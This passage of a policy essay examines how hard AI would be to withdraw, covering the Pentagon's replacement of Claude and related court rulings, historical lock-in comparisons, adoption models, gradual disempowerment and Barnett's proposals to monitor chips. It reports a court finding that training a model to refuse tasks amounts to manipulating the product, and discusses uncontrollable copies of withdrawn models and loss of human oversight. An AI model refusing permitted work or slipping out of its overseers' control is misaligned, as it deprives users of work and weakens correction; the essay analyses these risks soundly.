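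Losses in productivity are harder to establish. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government computers. But the official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's own AI platform, which could not run agents or read email. A better comparison would be between people using different models with the same tools.

Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong in any case to rely on one model, because it might have fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon now plans to use several, which should make the next change of supplier cheaper.

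### The court cases

The government had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each declaration in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

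On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives were good. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on the company's theoretical ability to update the software. Any supplier that trains and updates its own model could do the same, so this concern about dependence extends well beyond Anthropic.

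Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

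Trump's ban on Anthropic's products was ordered for every federal agency, but for now it covers only defence work by the Pentagon and its contractors. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using the products (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That same month, Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user until 31 October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026).

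### One kind of use, and AI in general

Withdrawals of AI from one kind of use have been small or easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that the programming forum Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers because too few were correct. But programmers could still ask a chatbot the same questions, and research they cite found that ChatGPT had drawn people away from such forums. The Norwegian colonoscopy study removed AI from a medical task more completely and found no clear loss of performance, but it included only 13 doctors.

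None of these cases cut people off from AI altogether. Italian programmers had other chatbots, GPT-4o's users had GPT-5, and most of the Pentagon's work moved to models from OpenAI and xAI. The staff who went back to Excel came closest to working without AI, though only for some tasks. Meanwhile, other parts of the department were relying on AI more. One official told Vincent that staff must now run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

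## Whether AI lock-in would be milder, comparable or worse

How hard AI would be to withdraw depends on how much of it a government wanted to stop. Companies already replace individual models every year or two, but no country has tried to give up AI altogether. Five features of the older technologies affected how long they stayed in use, and AI differs from them on most of the five:

| Feature | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | CFCs | Fossil fuels | AI |
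|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the equipment | Cars: one or two decades | Buildings: many decades | Refrigerators: one or two decades | Power plants: 30 to 60 years | Models: a year or two. Chips: about five years. Data centre buildings: decades |
| Substitutes | Alcohol at first, better refining later | Other materials for most uses | Ready for spray cans, eight to ten years away for refrigeration | Expensive until about 2010 | Usually another model. Without AI, human work |
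| Visibility of harm | Low without blood tests | Low for decades | Low without measurements of the upper air | Low at first | High for a car crash, low for lost skill |
| Producers | Very few | Mines in a few countries | Few, with large plants | Thousands | Few leading developers, very few makers of advanced chips |
| Residual use | Small aircraft | Old buildings | Old equipment, some illegal production | Unknown | Copied models |

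The clearest reason to expect milder lock-in with AI is that its equipment is short-lived, but replacing equipment quickly ends a harm only if the new equipment doesn't cause it too. Americans replaced their cars several times between the 1920s and the 1970s, and each new generation of cars still ran on leaded fuel.

### One model

A single model should be easier to withdraw than any of the four older technologies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after releasing it, and people who used it for work could switch to a newer model the same day. Withdrawing a model can end a harm peculiar to that model, such as excessive flattery, but probably not a harm that comes from the way people use chatbots in general. For example, a student who learns less mathematics with one chatbot is likely to learn less with another.

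A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people hold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how easily such copies spread. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

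Leaded gasoline and CFC-11 were in some ways easier to cut off than AI models would be. Motorists burned leaded gasoline within days of buying it, so its use depended on constant new supply, and scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 emissions in the air. A copied AI model doesn't run out, and someone running it on a small scale leaves little evidence, though they still need chips and electricity.

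How much the remaining copies of a withdrawn model matter depends on how much harm one user can do. If a chatbot harms people by encouraging unhealthy attachment, a few thousand people using old copies would suffer a tiny fraction of the harm that hundreds of millions of users could. That residual use would be like the continued use of leaded fuel in small aircraft. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one copy might be enough to cause serious harm, and withdrawing the model after its release could be harder than ending the use of leaded gasoline or CFCs.

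### One supplier

A customer can switch suppliers fairly easily when rivals sell something similar. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, whereas American chlorine makers have up to 12 years to replace their asbestos sheets.

Governments could make AI suppliers harder to leave by reducing competition in the name of safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation" policies. These policies try to limit how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would leave many products relying on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of them, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows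 in the 2000s. A government would also find it much harder to suspend one of two licensed suppliers than one of twenty.

Barnett recommends concentrating advanced chips in a small number of large data centres, where smaller customers would rent computing power. Governments could then monitor what the chips are doing, much as they could police CFCs at a few factories.

These positions are partly compatible, because twenty competing developers could all rent chips from a few monitored data centres. They conflict over open-weight models. A customer who has downloaded a model no longer depends on its supplier, but nobody can take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous.

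### One use

People can stop using AI for one purpose, such as screening job applicants, and keep it for everything else. The United States similarly banned CFCs in most spray cans while still allowing them in refrigerators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to have time for such decisions because they think AI will take decades to transform the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of changing how organisations work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical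 methods. One hospital program for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in use.

The figures on working hours are more than two years old, and software developers have since come to rely on AI much more. The general point about slow change is still plausible, but people can come to depend heavily on a technology they adopt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Those changes also made electricity very hard to give up.

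A slow spread helps only if somebody uses the time to act. Leaded gasoline took about 15 years to reach 70 percent of the American market, and the government did almost nothing to restrict it in those years.

Regulators will probably act sooner when they can see who caused the harm. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and lost its licence. Waymo kept operating, so stopping a dangerous operator did not require stopping all self-driving cars.

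Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently from transport. The algorithms that choose what users see are a form of AI, and people have blamed them for many social problems. But it is "extremely hard" to attribute those problems to a particular product, researchers still disagree, and regulators have been slow. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

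Lost skill and emotional attachment, two of the harms most closely tied to dependence on AI, are more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, because their cause is hard to trace. A hospital can't easily tell whether a doctor missed a growth because relying on an AI program the year before had weakened the doctor's skill. Companies could exploit that uncertainty as the lead industry did, by insisting on proof of harm that only they could afford to look for.

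They also concede that people might adopt AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. As of April 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but they thought regulation was already too slow for the existing pace of adoption. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it offers little reassurance about systems that help choose targets.

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a harm and recover from it, because nobody can reliably predict which harms AI will cause. Governments would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, fund early warning systems, and help hospitals and power companies defend themselves. They would also encourage competing models and have several regulators instead of one. Much of this would help whether AI progress is fast or slow.

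Some of these measures could increase dependence on AI, though. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. That is probably good advice, but a hospital that relies on AI to keep attackers out can't easily stop using it. Resilience to misuse is therefore different from being able to manage without AI, which requires backup systems and staff who still practise working without it.

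Governments have also been slow to adopt the policy. In a later reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, and blame a political system in which many agencies would have to cooperate. They add that companies' slow adoption of AI gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool.

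Withdrawing one use of AI could be as quick as withdrawing thalidomide or as slow as withdrawing leaded gasoline. The speed will depend mostly on how visible the harm is and whether people can still do the task another way.

### How quickly to adopt something that may be hard to leave

If people may not be able to stop using a technology, it makes sense to be careful about starting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) work out how careful to be. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be very harmful, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector that can go back to the old technology does so, but some can't.

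Each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × cost of being stuck

In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being the harmful kind. If it is, the disaster has about a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and when it happens, half the sectors using the technology will be stuck with it. A sector that adopts the technology at the start therefore has a 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck in the first year (20 percent of 5 percent, halved).

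In the least dangerous sector, the damage would cancel out everything the sector produced. Being stuck would cost the equivalent of 50 years of output at the current level, so a 0.5 percent chance of being stuck has an expected cost of 25 percent of a year's output. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody should adopt it yet. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent, and the expected cost to about 10.5 percent of a year's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the new one will by then be about 13 percent better, so this sector should switch.

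More dangerous sectors should wait longer. The damage in the worst one is five times its output. With these assumptions, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
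| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the model implies that sectors should eventually be more cautious about a technology that improves faster. It assumes that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so the potential damage also grows faster. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

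The result depends heavily on the chance of being stuck. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 50, all sectors could adopt the slower-improving technology after about 22 years instead of 43. If every sector could always switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. By this reasoning, a hospital that keeps its staff able to work without AI can safely adopt AI sooner.

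Unregulated companies would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A single tax on all uses would slow adoption without changing the order of sectors. Banning AI from only the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period could change the order, but regulators would need to know roughly which sectors those are.

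The timetable of 40 to 60 years is only an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, and they assumed that half the sectors would be stuck with the technology. In the model, society also learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, some early trials would be worth the risk. Faster adoption could also be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

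Two other assumptions in the model are probably too optimistic for AI. The first is that each sector's chance of being stuck is independent of the others'. Many sectors may rely on the same suppliers and lose the same skills, so they could all get stuck together. The second is that this chance is no higher after 20 years of use than after one. Going back to unaided work is likely to get harder as the people who remember how to do it retire.

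### When more use makes the work worse

Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster arrives suddenly, but the harm from AI could also build up as more people rely on it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this by changing Arthur's equation for competing technologies. Hila replaces each user's fixed value for the technology with the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes:

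U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

Here U is the payoff to each user, n is the number of people using AI in this way, P is the quality of the work, C is the effort, and r is the benefit from each additional user. Quality falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at judging what AI produces. In Hila's text, quality can improve at first, but the condition attached to the equation requires it to fall from the start.

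Suppose 100 people in a profession use AI. Those who check its work produce work of quality 10 with an effort of 1.25. Those who don't check need an effort of only 1, but the quality of their work starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 for each person who stops checking. Everyone also gains 0.1 for each person who works the same way as they do, perhaps because employers set deadlines to suit the usual method.

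| People not checking | Quality of unchecked work | Payoff from not checking | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 60 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| 90 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 9 |

Once more than about 53 people stop checking, the rest do better by stopping too. Everyone then ends up with a payoff of 15 and work of quality 5, whereas each would have had a payoff of 18 if everyone had kept checking. Each extra person who stops lowers the quality of unchecked work by 0.05 but adds 0.1 to the benefit of working that way, so not checking becomes more attractive even as the work gets worse. If quality fell by more than 0.12 for each person who stopped, checking would give a higher payoff however many people had stopped.

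Hila calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not checking, regardless of what the others do. The problem in this example is easier to fix, because people are happy to check as long as most others do. A professional body could announce a common rule, and members would want to follow it once they expected their colleagues to. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the body would have to keep enforcing the rule. The equation alone doesn't establish which of these problems a real profession faces.

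The model has no data behind it, and it leaves out improvements in AI, which could raise the quality of unchecked work faster than careless use lowers it. Hila also describes less gloomy outcomes, in which a minority keeps checking, or institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show their sources. The model is mainly useful for showing how a profession could become more dependent on AI while the work got worse, without any company hiding evidence or lobbying.

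### AI in general

Giving up AI in general would be harder than dropping one use because hospitals, banks, armies and government offices could all depend on the same technology for essential work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that growing reliance on AI could make people permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

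One argument is that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people they no longer needed.

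Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that trusted its AI. People would also stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take over, even before it could do them. If a profession with 30-year careers and an even spread of ages stopped training recruits, it would lose a third of its members to retirement in ten years, even if the rest kept all their skills.

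The usual protections against harmful technologies could weaken together. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that gained from AI would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. The government might also get most of its tax revenue from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

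A government in that position would have trouble ordering a withdrawal. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the existing law is. Officials reviewing an AI system might need another AI system to understand it. None of the older technologies created quite this problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not need leaded gasoline to analyse its harms. Oil-funded governments are the closest precedent, since they lose income by acting against oil, but their officials can still judge the evidence themselves.

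This would be far worse than ordinary dependence lock-in, which people can escape, though with difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. But they support their case mainly with reasoning and historical comparisons, and don't show that any government is already close to that point.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is valid against the extreme version of the argument, which depends on machines being able to replace people in nearly every role. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying and supervising AI's work instead of being replaced, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But ordinary dependence can develop without continued progress, as it did with leaded gasoline, which became hard to give up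 even though the additive didn't improve.

Barnett is less pessimistic about dependence than Kulveit and colleagues. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI, and rates how reversible each would be. He considers the release of catastrophically dangerous models "almost impossible" to reverse, but widespread dependence on AI only "difficult". These ratings are his own judgments, and he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, which seems optimistic, since he also expects dependence on AI to strengthen that influence.

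Barnett also separates building new AI from running existing systems. In the plan he favours, governments would ban very large training runs, but people could keep using today's models unless those models were catastrophically dangerous. Hospitals and programmers, for example, could keep the AI software they already use. Dependence on existing AI is therefore a much weaker argument against halting development than against withdrawing AI. Investors would still object, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

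The distinction holds only if governments act early enough. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor the chips that could run it. If they could not trust that monitoring, Barnett's last resort would be to switch off the chips, which would also take away useful AI.

Governments may also fear that stopping alone would help their rivals. The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to reduce a similar problem, making it costly to stay outside the treaty. With AI, a country might instead gain a military advantage by refusing to join an agreement or by cheating on it. Barnett therefore thinks each side would need to verify that the others were complying. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles much more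 easily than copies of a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that countries have little reason to race to use unsafe AI at home, since most accidents would hurt their own citizens. They compare AI with nuclear power, which many countries restricted without waiting for others, and not with nuclear weapons. This is a good answer for uses such as deciding welfare claims, and Italy did block ChatGPT on its own. But it doesn't apply to military AI. When the Pentagon removed Claude during a war, it moved most of the work to rival models.

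If a government tried to end all use of generative AI today, people could probably take back much of the work, since they were doing it in 2022. The change would be expensive, but for most countries it would be less disruptive than giving up fossil fuels as quickly. AI will become harder to give up if organisations stop training people to work without it, and harder still if governments come to need AI to decide whether to keep it.
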